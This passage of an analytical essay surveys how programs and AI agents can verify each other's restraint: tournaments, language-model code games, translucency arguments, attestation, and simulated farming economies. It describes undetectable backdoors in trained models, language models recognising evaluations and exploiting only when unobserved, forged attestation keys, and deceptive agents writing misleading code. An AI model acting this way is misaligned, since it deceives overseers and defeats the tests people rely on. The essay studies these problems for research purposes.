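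The two programs with the highest averages in the rerun, 37.1 and 36.2, still showed little restraint. The runner-up had exploited every opponent in the original contest, although its author had designed it to copy programs that passed a test and had expected much more mutual cooperation. The leading program exploited every opponent except those that refrained unconditionally. It waited nine seconds before exploiting an opponent. The rules cut off any program after ten, so an opponent that simulated it carelessly would run out of time and lose a point. This delay was a permitted exploit of the tournament itself, because lowering a rival's score helped in the rankings even though the organiser had chosen the payoffs so that nobody would want to make another program fail.

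Programming errors accounted for some of the other results. One author wrote an elaborate simulator that crashed whenever the opponent's code used a common command. Another entry refrained when it played the runner-up because it found the word "quine" in the runner-up's code. The contest also had only one generation, so programs that did well against weak entries never had to face a population of successful ones. Duclaux and colleagues, who took some of their programs from this tournament, studied successive generations, but they also checked every outcome by proof, which few owners could do.

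### Programs that language models wrote

Language models can now write such programs and read other people's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models read by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was mostly following the logic. Models did worse on strategies that make random choices, which had also caused trouble for the programs in 2013.

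DupocBot requires proof, and 84% accuracy falls well short of that. The test also covered only one kind of partner, and a program that cooperates with a partner that always refrains may still exploit the program that is reading it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code as it played. The models then saw the results and the opponent's code, and rewrote their own programs for the next match, for ten matches in all. The researchers gave the models one of three instructions:

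- The *payoff maximisers* had only to maximise their score.
- The *cooperative* agents were to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves.
- The *deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent, including through the appearance or logic of their code.

A second model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. In its classification, the deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to regularly use feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead. Even so, they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types, but they relied heavily on countermeasures. Their restraint was conditional, so their results don't show that an agent could survive without defending itself.

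The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. After that, they relied more on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, often becoming variants of tit-for-tat. The models still adjusted their strategies between matches, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of their later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Reading code during play seems to matter less once two agents have dealt with each other for a while.

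The researchers also used the average scores to run replicator dynamics with the three types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting shares determined which emerged. In the *Coin Game*, two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins as well as their own. A player gains 1 point from any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes one of theirs. Here the payoff maximisers took over the population from every starting point. Reciprocity is harder to program in this game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may explain the difference.

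These results come from one model and ten runs per pairing. The types have different instructions but may make similar moves, so a stable population of deceptive agents could still cooperate much of the time.

Writing strategies in ordinary language is one way to avoid the difficulty of programming them. In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, a contest announced in 2025, participants submit a few paragraphs describing how their agent behaves. A language model reads both agents' descriptions and determines how one agent divides a fixed sum with the other. Payoffs rise with the logarithm of the amount received, so an equal split gives the highest combined payoff. Plain text is easier to write than a program that analyses other programs, but it can contain wording meant to sway the model. The organisers review the entries and reject clear attempts to do this.

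### Models that cannot read each other

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games where individual and common interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the models played once, without seeing each other's code or past behaviour, all six defected throughout, including the larger models and those that reason at length before answering.

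The researchers then let the models play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's history, sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves, or hand the decision to a mediator. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repeated play was much less effective when models faced a variety of partners. Under all four arrangements taken together, replicator dynamics increased cooperation, whereas selection in the unmodified games would favour defection.

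A mediator that reads no code can achieve much of what DupocBot does. Suppose everyone knows that the mediator will refrain for both agents if both hand it their decisions, and will exploit on behalf of an agent if only that agent does so. With the standard payoffs, two agents that use the mediator get 2 each. An agent that uses it gets 0 against a literalist and 3 against an unconditional refrainer, the same as a literalist would get. So using the mediator is never worse than exploiting, and it is better whenever the other agent uses it too.

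Tewolde and colleagues gave the models selfish goals, and the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest. The experiment therefore shows how models behave when an owner asks for the highest payoff, but not how they would behave if the owner also asked them to respect the purpose of the rules.

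## What inspection can and cannot verify

DupocBot reads its partner's complete code, while the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested in single rounds saw nothing of each other. Most agents are in between, able to find out something about a partner before they act but sometimes mistaken about it.

### How good recognition has to be

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that a person who cares only about her own interests still has reason to be moral. His *constrained maximiser* refrains from taking advantage of people she expects to do the same, but does not refrain with anyone else. A *straightforward maximiser*, who corresponds to a literalist, always makes whichever move benefits her most. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes a two-step argument that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because people who have it do better with one another, and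 that it is then rational to act on it.

An agent may not act on the disposition that inspection reveals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a player has little reason to expect a partner to carry out a visible intention if the partner would benefit from ignoring it. This objection mostly doesn't apply to programs, because they run the code their owners submitted. The philosopher Peter Danielson therefore treated the problem as one of designing agents that would do well against many kinds of opponent.

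Whether an agent benefits from acquiring the disposition depends on how well others can read its intentions. Nobody can read another person's intentions perfectly, but people often predict one another well, so Gauthier called them *translucent*. The encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

Suppose a restrained agent refrains only when it takes its partner for another restrained agent. Let *p* be the chance that two restrained agents recognise each other, *q* the chance that a literalist passes as restrained, and *r* the restrained share of the population. When recognition fails, both agents exploit and get 0. With the standard payoffs, the averages are:

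- restrained agent: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- literalist: 3*rq*

Restraint therefore pays when

p/q > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the population is restrained, *p* must be more than twice *q*. If only a tenth is, *p* must be more than six times *q*, because restrained agents rarely meet one another and have many chances to be deceived. Even if almost all agents are restrained, *p* must be more than 1.5 times *q*.

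For given values of *p* and *q*, the formula also gives the share of restrained agents above which they multiply and below which they die out. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.3, that share is a quarter. No literalist can pass DupocBot's test, so its *q* is zero and it gains an advantage over literalists at any share, as long as reading code doesn't lower its payoff.

*Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, in which one restrained agent recognises the other but is not recognised in return. Suppose each agent independently recognises the other with probability *s*. With the standard payoffs, it gives up *s* on average by refraining and gains 3*s* from its partner's restraint, for an average of 2*s*. The condition therefore still holds, with *s* in place of *p*.

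Franssen also objects that the argument may work only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This objection matters less under selection, where agents follow fixed rules and nobody has to choose a disposition. It matters more for owners choosing programs, because each owner's best choice depends on what the others choose. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.3, an owner does best to submit whichever type of program nearly everyone else submits, whether restrained or literalist.

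Capraro and Halpern (2016) use translucency to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In their account, a player who thinks of defecting worries that the other will sense the change of plan. Suppose the other player notices with probability *v* and exploits in return. Switching from restraint to exploitation then gives 3(1 − *v*) on average, which is less than the 2 from staying restrained if *v* is above 1/3. The risk of detection can therefore deter switching even if almost two-thirds of switches would go unnoticed, provided that everyone starts out restrained.

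### Mimicry

Literalists benefit from looking restrained, so *q* is unlikely to stay fixed. If *p* is 0.9 and better imitation raises *q* from 0.3 to 0.5, restrained agents need to make up 62.5% of the population, instead of 25%, for restraint to be an advantage. If *q* rises to 0.6, restraint isn't an advantage at any share.

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function, Would He Want One with a Conscience?* (1987), the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can benefit its owner if it comes with signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. If dishonest people could imitate the signs perfectly, honest people would lose the benefit. If imitation is imperfect but takes effort to detect, Frank expected honest and dishonest people to coexist. When nearly everyone is honest, few people look closely, so imitators do well. As imitators become common, people look closely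 again.

When reading code carried a penalty, restrained programs and literalists did not settle into a stable mixture like Frank's. One likely reason is that each program either always checked its partner or never did. Checking could therefore spread only as fast as the programs that did it, which is much slower than people can become suspicious.

Some experimental evidence is less favorable to restraint than Frank's argument. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people who intended to defect were more likely to be chosen as partners than people who intended to cooperate, unless institutions made it likely that players would meet cooperators. Being chosen isn't quite the same as being trusted, but if it is a fair guide to trust, *q* was higher than *p*, and restraint would fail however common it was.

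*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that evolution cannot produce physical characteristics that reliably reveal how their owner will behave. The impostors who copied the secret handshake illustrate this difficulty. The paper also argues that complete transparency is logically inconsistent, but that partial transparency can support conditional cooperation. The inconsistency arises when one player's strategy is to copy the other's move and the other's strategy is to do the opposite, because no pair of moves satisfies both. Programs such as DupocBot avoid this problem by making a default move when their search fails.

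### Evolution when preferences are visible, hidden or partly visible

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied populations in which agents act on inherited preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how fast the agents multiply.

If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, the efficient outcome is mutual restraint. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual exploitation. Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes without random choices, the efficiency requirement still holds when preferences are almost always visible, and the Nash requirement still holds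 when they are almost always hidden. But an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may lose its stability if agents have even a very small chance of seeing them.

The newcomers who can invade a population of literalists behave much as in the secret handshake. They exploit everyone except partners they recognize as fellow newcomers, so they gain from meeting one another and lose nothing to literalists. They spread as long as there is any chance of seeing a partner's type. Full restraint is still not stable when that chance is small, because it requires agents not to exploit partners whose type they cannot see. A literalist could then exploit them and usually go unnoticed.

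In Dekel and colleagues' model, an agent either sees its partner's preferences correctly or doesn't see them at all, so a false sign never leads it to mistake a literalist for a restrained agent. Gauthier's condition is much more demanding because it allows for such mistakes. Whether restraint gets started may therefore depend more on how often agents mistake literalists for restrained partners than on how often they see a partner's preferences at all.

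Chassang takes from this literature the idea that visible preferences can work as commitments. He adds that biology fixes this visibility for animals, whereas designers choose it for AI agents. Designers can then ask how much others need to see.

### Partial knowledge of a program

Duclaux and colleagues model this *partial transparency* by giving each program a *belief* about its partner, which is a list of possible programs with a probability for each. They used the same eight programs as in their simulations with full transparency. The probability of a candidate falls as its distance from the program actually submitted grows. They measured distance in two ways:

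- The *behavioural* distance is the number of opponents, out of the eight, against which two programs make different moves.
- The *syntactic* distance is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

For each candidate, a program works out whether it would refrain if it were certain of facing that candidate. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates towards which it would refrain, and refrains if the total reaches a threshold called the *caution parameter*. Suppose DupocBot assigns a probability of 50% to facing another DupocBot, 30% to an unconditional refrainer and 20% to a literalist. It would refrain towards the first two but not the literalist, so the total is 80%. With a caution parameter of 0.8 it refrains, and with 0.9 it exploits. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can therefore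 refrain towards a literalist by mistake.

The *transparency level* measures how much of the uncertainty about a partner's identity a signal removes. Let B be the partner's program, drawn at random from *N* programs, and let S be a candidate drawn from the resulting belief. The level is

t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N

where H(B | S) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains after seeing S. With eight programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. A level of 0 means the signal is useless for identifying the partner, and a level of 1 means it identifies the partner exactly.

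Duclaux and colleagues raised the level in steps of 0.01 and looked for the lowest one at which some equilibrium had every program refraining.

| Caution parameter | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

At a level of 0.48, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as if three programs were equally likely. At 0.07, it is as if nearly seven were equally likely.

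The same thresholds applied under selection. With behavioural signals and a caution parameter of 0.8, every equilibrium at level 0.47 was mutual exploitation, while at 0.48 every simulated population reached full restraint. Populations below the threshold ended in mutual exploitation, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they kept cycling among four programs and both partners refrained in about a fifth of meetings.

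These results assume that DupocBot cannot find the disputed proofs about DBot and EBot. If it can, full restraint is still the outcome at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. At the higher caution settings, restraint can be an equilibrium at some low levels of transparency, stop being one as transparency rises, and become one again at higher levels.

The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. A belief always gives its highest probability to the true partner, because that is the only one of the eight programs at distance zero. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would identify its partner correctly at any level above 0. The transparency level measures what one random draw from the belief would reveal, but a program receives the whole belief.

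A caution parameter of 1 requires full transparency for a similar reason. Below full transparency, every belief gives the literalist some probability, so the total probability of the restrained candidates never reaches 1. DupocBot refrains towards three of the eight programs: the unconditional refrainer, TitForTatBot and its own copy. A different signal, revealing only whether the partner was one of these three, would be enough for a maximally cautious DupocBot to refrain towards a copy of itself, even though the signal's transparency level would be only about 0.32.

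### A single number can be enough

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that restraint may need very little information. In its model, each program sees only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. One example uses the standard payoffs with 1 added to each.

Each owner chooses a threshold, and her program refrains from exploiting if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both programs always refrain. If one owner lowers hers to 0.9, her program receives a number between 0.1 and 1.1, so it exploits 20% of the time and saves her 0.2 on average. But the other program receives numbers in the same range and exploits 10% of the time, which loses her 0.3 on average, so she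 does better to keep her threshold at 1.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this one number can support the same cooperative outcomes as reading the complete code. The measure needs only two values, so a single bit can support mutual restraint, provided it changes when an owner replaces the agreed program. If the number is always the same, the game has only its ordinary equilibria.

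Someone still has to supply the number, and the players have to believe it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest using a mediator, or relying on common knowledge that both programs came from the same code base.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result about when information fails to help. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every possible move, it could submit a substitute that makes that move on that belief and looks the same to the other program.

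If both players have undetectable deviations, the moves in any equilibrium without randomisation form an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. Suppose Ada's and Ben's programs are in equilibrium, but Ada's move is not her best reply to Ben's.
2. Ada replaces her program with one that makes the best reply and looks the same to Ben's program.
3. Ben's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move.
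4. Ada's payoff rises, so the original programs were not in equilibrium after all.

The same argument applies to Ben, so each move must be a best reply to the other. Conversely, programs that always play an ordinary Nash equilibrium are still in equilibrium, because they ignore what they observe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players exploit if even one of them can deviate undetectably. Suppose Ada can. She exploits in every such equilibrium, because exploiting is always her best reply. Ben would then get −1 if his program refrained, and he can secure 0 by submitting a literalist, so he exploits too, even if Ada can read his program perfectly.

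Restraint failed below the thresholds in the simulations because of how the programs responded to their beliefs. The theorem does not explain this exploitation. Undetectable deviations require each set of indistinguishable programs to include at least one for each move, so eight programs could form at most four such sets, but the simulated signals distinguished all eight whenever the transparency level was above 0. Real inspectors face a harder problem, because an owner may be able to change what an agent does without changing anything the inspector sees.

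### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

An owner who shows one program and runs another has an undetectable deviation of the simplest kind. *Remote attestation* uses a computer's hardware to prevent this. The processor contains a secret signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures. A check then works as follows:

1. The inspector reads the source code, builds the program from it and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes.
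2. The inspector sends the agent's machine a new random number.
3. The processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs it together with the random number.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. Intel and AMD offer attestation on server processors, and Nvidia offers it on data-centre graphics chips.

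Attestation works only if the signing key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Security researchers used it to extract keys that Intel's hardware relies on for attestation. With those keys, an owner could forge a valid answer. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is less of an obstacle here than it is for outsiders attacking a rented cloud server, because the owner of a literalist may also own the machine.

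Cryptographic proofs avoid this dependence on hardware. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the program and later proves that a particular output came from running that program, without revealing the code. Blockchain systems already use such proofs for large batches of transactions, but proofs for large neural networks are much harder to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters. Faster methods have appeared since, but proofs are still more practical for small programs, such as a bidding rule a few lines long.

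Both methods show which program ran, but not everything its owner did. A trader could submit an attested bidding program that never uses an exploit, then use exploits through a second program run under another name. An inspector would also have to check that the attested program doesn't take outside instructions, since a program that follows remote commands has the same hash whatever those commands are.

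### Whether a network's weights reveal its conduct

For a neural network, the equivalent of source code is mostly a long list of numbers called *weights*. An inspector who has the right weights may still be unable to tell what the network will do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note that successful networks usually have far more weights than input numbers. But if two networks read each other's weights, at least one must take in at least as many numbers as it has weights. They knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to do this.

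An owner can also hide behaviour on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a model can make it respond to a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the model can feasibly find an input on which it differs from one trained without the backdoor. For certain simpler training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. This second result does not cover today's large language models, but it shows that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that others can detect hidden behaviour.

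Duclaux and colleagues expect help from *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal computations. If researchers could identify the part of a network that determines whether it refrains, other agents could respond to that part alone, just as the single similarity number needs to track only the decision at hand. Similarity itself might also help when two agents run the same model, but only if they make that decision in similar ways, since two agents with the same weights may have opposite instructions.

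Training can make use of similarity between agents, at least in small experiments. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues randomly initialized two networks and trained each in turn to best respond to the other, and the networks generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

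Agents built on language models also have written instructions, which are easier to read than weights. In Chassang's simulated farms, each agent has a *constitution*, a short list of principles in ordinary language, such as returning at least half of the beer to humans. Possible trading partners read it before agreeing to trade. But a language model still has to interpret the text each time it acts. The agents also revise their constitutions after every round to improve their results, which can gradually weaken the principles that favour humans. An inspector who approved a constitution several rounds ago may therefore know little about the current one.

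### Whether tests resemble real use

When nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its code or weights, an inspector can test the agent. Duclaux and colleagues treat such tests as a case of partial transparency. If the inspector sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs, the owner can change how the program responds to every other input without being detected. Testing deters exploitation only if the program cannot distinguish a test from real use.

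Inspection can fail badly when software can detect the test, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars' software detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. It turned on the full pollution controls only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. This was cheating because the law banned such software, but an agent's owner could hide a permitted exploit in the same way.

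Language models can often recognise tests too. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models judge whether a record of an interaction came from a test or from real use. The best model rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real interaction 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. An agent could benefit from this ability without being right every time, by avoiding exploits whenever it suspects a test and using them only when it feels sure that the situation is real.

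Even if tests are indistinguishable from real use, rare exploits are hard to catch. If an agent uses an exploit in one situation in a thousand, a thousand random tests have a 63% chance of finding at least one. An inspector who sees no exploits in *n* tests can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% after a thousand tests. That may be enough when each exploit brings a small gain, but it offers less protection against an agent that waits for a rare occasion when an exploit is worth a great deal.

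An inspector can reduce the difference between tests and real use by examining records of real transactions. But this catches exploits only after they have happened, and only if the inspector knows what to look for.

### Exploits that nobody has foreseen

Even if an inspector has the right program and can prove exactly what it will do, the inspector still needs to know which moves count as exploits. DupocBot searches for a proof that the other program refrains from the exploit. Refraining has an exact meaning in the payoff table because there are only two moves, and one is labelled as the exploit. In a real mechanism, someone has to define the exploit precisely enough for a proof.

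Suppose the shopkeepers who share the free parking bays buy self-driving cars, and each demands proof that the others' cars never go straight from one free bay to another. A car that circles the block between bays meets this requirement but still takes up a customer's space all day. Baseball had the same problem before Reddy Mack's play. A correct proof that Louisville's players never interfered with a catcher while they were base runners would not have ruled out Mack's block, because he had already crossed home plate and was no longer a base runner.

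An exploit that the definition leaves out is in effect an undetectable deviation. A spirit-respecting agent and a literalist that has discovered the exploit both pass the inspection, so *p* and *q* are equal for that exploit, and their ratio of 1 is below the minimum of 1.5 in Gauthier's condition. Better proofs don't help, because they prove the same incomplete statement.

One response is to define restraint by listing allowed behaviour instead of forbidden behaviour. An agent that does only what is on the list cannot use a new exploit unless the list already permits it. But the list also excludes new moves that are fair. A seller who invents a better way to deliver goods would look like a literalist, and conditional programs would retaliate against her. A list of forbidden behaviour would allow both her invention and new exploits.

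Lists of allowed behaviour can also fail when each step is harmless but the combination is not. The shopkeeper may park for less than two hours, drive away and park in another bay. Any sensible list would allow each of these steps, but together they make up the exploit. The list therefore has to describe whole courses of action, which makes it longer and more likely to exclude something fair.

Some definitions of an exploit depend on facts that inspecting the agent cannot reveal. For example, whether an athlete's use of an asthma drug is an exploit can depend on whether the athlete needs it as medicine. A program that ranks schools for a family could come with a proof that it always submits the preferences the parents typed in, but under the Boston mechanism the parents could still strategise by typing in false ones.

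A definition of exploits could refer to harm instead of particular moves, and so cover exploits that nobody has thought of. But as Heath observed, nearly every competitive move harms a rival, so the definition would have to separate the harm that defeats a mechanism's purpose from the harm that fair competition causes. A proof that an agent avoids the first kind would also need an accurate model of how each move affects everyone else. A person or a language model could instead judge whether a move respects the mechanism's purpose. Nobody would then have to write the definition in advance, but the judgment would lack the certainty of a proof, and two judges may disagree.

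Whether a list of allowed behaviour works better than a list of forbidden behaviour depends mainly on how varied the fair moves are. In a school-assignment system, an agent's whole job is to submit the family's true ranking, so a list of allowed behaviour excludes little of value, even though nobody can check that the family is sincere. In a market where firms compete by finding new things to do, such a list would exclude much of what the market is for. A list of forbidden behaviour is more practical there, but someone has to add each new exploit before the literalists who use it take over.

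## Refusing to deal with agents that do not share the restraint

When an exploit harms only outsiders, retaliating in kind deters nobody. But agents often need one another for something else, such as trade, so a restrained agent can punish literalists by refusing to trade with them. Chassang uses his model of a farming economy to ask whether such refusals can keep AI agents sharing with humans.

### The farming game

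In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and each reads the other's constitution. If both agree to trade, they both get beer; otherwise, neither does. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and expansion, and any vacant farm it acquires follows the same constitution. Chassang assumes that each farm follows the constitution it shows its partners.

In the mathematical version, a successful trade gives each farm 1 unit of beer. A literalist farm keeps all of it, which breaks no rule of the game but defeats the purpose of feeding humans. Suppose restrained farms send half their beer to humans. If every farm trades with every other, a literalist invests twice as much as a restrained farm, and literalists grow from 1% to half of the population in about 5.3 average farm lifetimes.

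### Why a chain of rules unravels

A restrained farm could refuse to trade with farms that don't share. Some farms might then share but still trade with literalists, so a further rule could tell farms to refuse those farms as well. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is stable. Suppose every farm follows these three:

1. Send half your beer to humans.
2. Refuse farms that lack rule 1.
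3. Refuse farms that lack rule 2.

No farm checks whether its partner has rule 3, so a newcomer without it keeps every trading partner. It does at least as well as the residents, so selection doesn't remove it. Once rule 3 has disappeared, nobody checks for rule 2, which can disappear in the same way. Nothing then protects rule 1, and a newcomer that drops it doubles its investment.

The early steps may be slow. While every farm follows all the rules, no farm refuses to deal with another, so a farm without rule 3 earns exactly what the others earn and spreads only by chance, as unconditional refrainers did among DupocBots. It gains an advantage only when there are farms without rule 2 to trade with. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* describes the same pattern in research on punishment, where it is called the *second-order free-rider problem*. Cooperators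 who leave the punishing to others displace the punishers, and defectors then displace the cooperators.

A population of only literalists is stable, because a newcomer that shares has less to invest, and one that refuses to deal with literalists has almost nobody to trade with.

### A rule that requires itself

Chassang's remedy is a final rule that requires a farm to refuse any partner that lacks even one of the farm's own rules, including this one. He calls a farm that shares and follows this rule an *altruistic norm enforcer*. A farm that drops any of the rules loses its partners, so all of them are enforced.

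Suppose newcomers make up a share *x* of the population. Norm enforcers trade only with one another and give away half their beer, so they invest 0.5(1 − *x*) on average. The newcomers can trade only among themselves and invest at most *x*. Norm enforcers therefore do better as long as *x* is below 1/3. If they give away a share *s* of their beer instead of half, the limit is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). When they give away 90%, the limit is about 9%, so more generous populations are easier to invade.

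The strictest version of the rule has the same weakness as CliqueBot, because it makes farms refuse anyone who differs from them at all. Chassang also allows a version in which farms refuse only partners who are less committed than they are in some respect.

Norm enforcers cannot spread from small numbers, because a few of them among literalists find hardly anyone to trade with. Exclusion can work better when the benefit stays inside the group. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, modelled cooperators who shut free riders out of a shared benefit, leaving more for everyone else. They found that this could overcome the difficulty that rare punishers face among free riders. Chassang's farms, by contrast, lose a trade with each refusal and get nothing back from the beer they send away.

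### What repeated mutation does

The stability test considers one small group of newcomers at a time. In a finite population whose constitutions keep changing, literalists may eventually exceed the limit by chance. Chassang models this with norm enforcers and literalists, replacing one farm at a time. When mutations are very rare, the population nearly always consists of a single type, and its long-run composition depends on how easily a single newcomer can take over.

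With *N* farms, the chances of a takeover are:

- one literalist among norm enforcers: 1/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹
- one norm enforcer among literalists: ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))ᴺ⁻¹

With ten farms that give away half their beer, literalists have a 2.6% chance of taking over and norm enforcers have a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Because literalists are 512 times as likely to take over, norm enforcers hold the population only about 0.2% of the time in the long run. That share approaches zero as the population grows.

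But with 100 farms, a lone literalist's chance of taking over is about 4 in a billion billion, so if mutations really were rare, norm enforcers would last longer than anyone needs to plan for. They are in danger much sooner if many constitutions change at once.

### Restraint that depends on numbers

Norm enforcers do badly in a minority because they go on giving beer away and refusing trades when they can least afford to. Chassang therefore proposes a *pragmatic norm enforcer*, which adjusts its behaviour to its own type's share of the population. In his numerical example, it behaves as follows:

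- Below 50%, it trades with everyone and gives nothing to humans.
- From 50% to 85%, it trades only with its own type and still gives nothing.
- From 85% to 95%, it gives an amount that rises steadily from nothing to half its beer.
- Above 95%, it gives half.

The table compares average investment when each kind of enforcer shares the population with literalists.

| Enforcers' share | Norm enforcer | Literalist among norm enforcers | Pragmatic enforcer | Literalist among pragmatic enforcers |
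|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| **60%** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **90%** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Pragmatic enforcers never do worse than literalists. While they are a minority, they earn the same as literalists, so only chance determines whether they increase. Once they are the majority, refusing to deal with literalists helps them, because they have more potential partners than the literalists do. At two thirds of the population, they could give away half their beer and still earn as much as the literalists. Chassang proves that if they don't start giving beer away before that point, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time in the long run.

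Pragmatic enforcers also recover far more easily than norm enforcers. With 30 farms and the thresholds above, Chassang's formulas give a single pragmatic enforcer among literalists about a 5% chance of taking over, compared with about 1 in 70 trillion for a single norm enforcer.

### A simulation with language models

Chassang tested these ideas on 100 farms that had to learn which seeds grew best, all run by OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna. He ran ten simulations for each starting constitution, each lasting 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced per round. A farm's only memory was its constitution, which was limited to ten principles of up to 50 words. After each round, every farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the farm's latest results. The model then revised every constitution as a whole.

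All the farms in a simulation started with the same constitution:

- The *altruist* constitution required a farm to send at least half its beer to humans.
- The *altruistic enforcer* constitution added a refusal to trade with partners who did not commit to sending at least 40%.
- The *norm enforcer* constitution also required partners to be selective in the same way.
- The *pragmatic* constitution kept these refusals only if the average share sent to humans in the last round was above 40%. Otherwise, a farm accepted any partner that sent something. It sent half its own beer if its partner was committed to sharing, and 30% if not.

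| Starting constitution | Share of beer reaching humans | Beer reaching humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| **Altruistic enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| **Norm enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| **Pragmatic norm enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

The norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than the altruistic enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that they produced 17% less, so humans received almost the same amount. The pragmatic enforcers lost as many trades as the norm enforcers but sent humans 25% more beer, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

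These percentages are averages over simulations in which every farm began committed to sending half. Sharing then declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, only about 6% of the beer reached humans under the first three. The share stayed higher throughout under the pragmatic constitution but still fell, so the simulation is evidence that refusal slows the decline, but not that it stops it. Refusals were supposed to protect sharing, but many farms were still rejecting partners at the end, when humans were getting very little.

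The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs each with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Chassang also ran two versions of the simulation with gpt-5-mini, once each. The pragmatic farms sent humans the most beer in both, but in one the norm enforcers sent less than the altruistic enforcers.

Selection may not be the only cause of the decline. A language model that rewrites a constitution to improve a farm's results may weaken the commitment to humans even if success doesn't affect which farms multiply. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses this problem in an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those running on GPT-4o. The paper addresses the problem by adding a neutral condition without selection. Chassang's main comparisons vary only the starting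 constitution, so they can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting.

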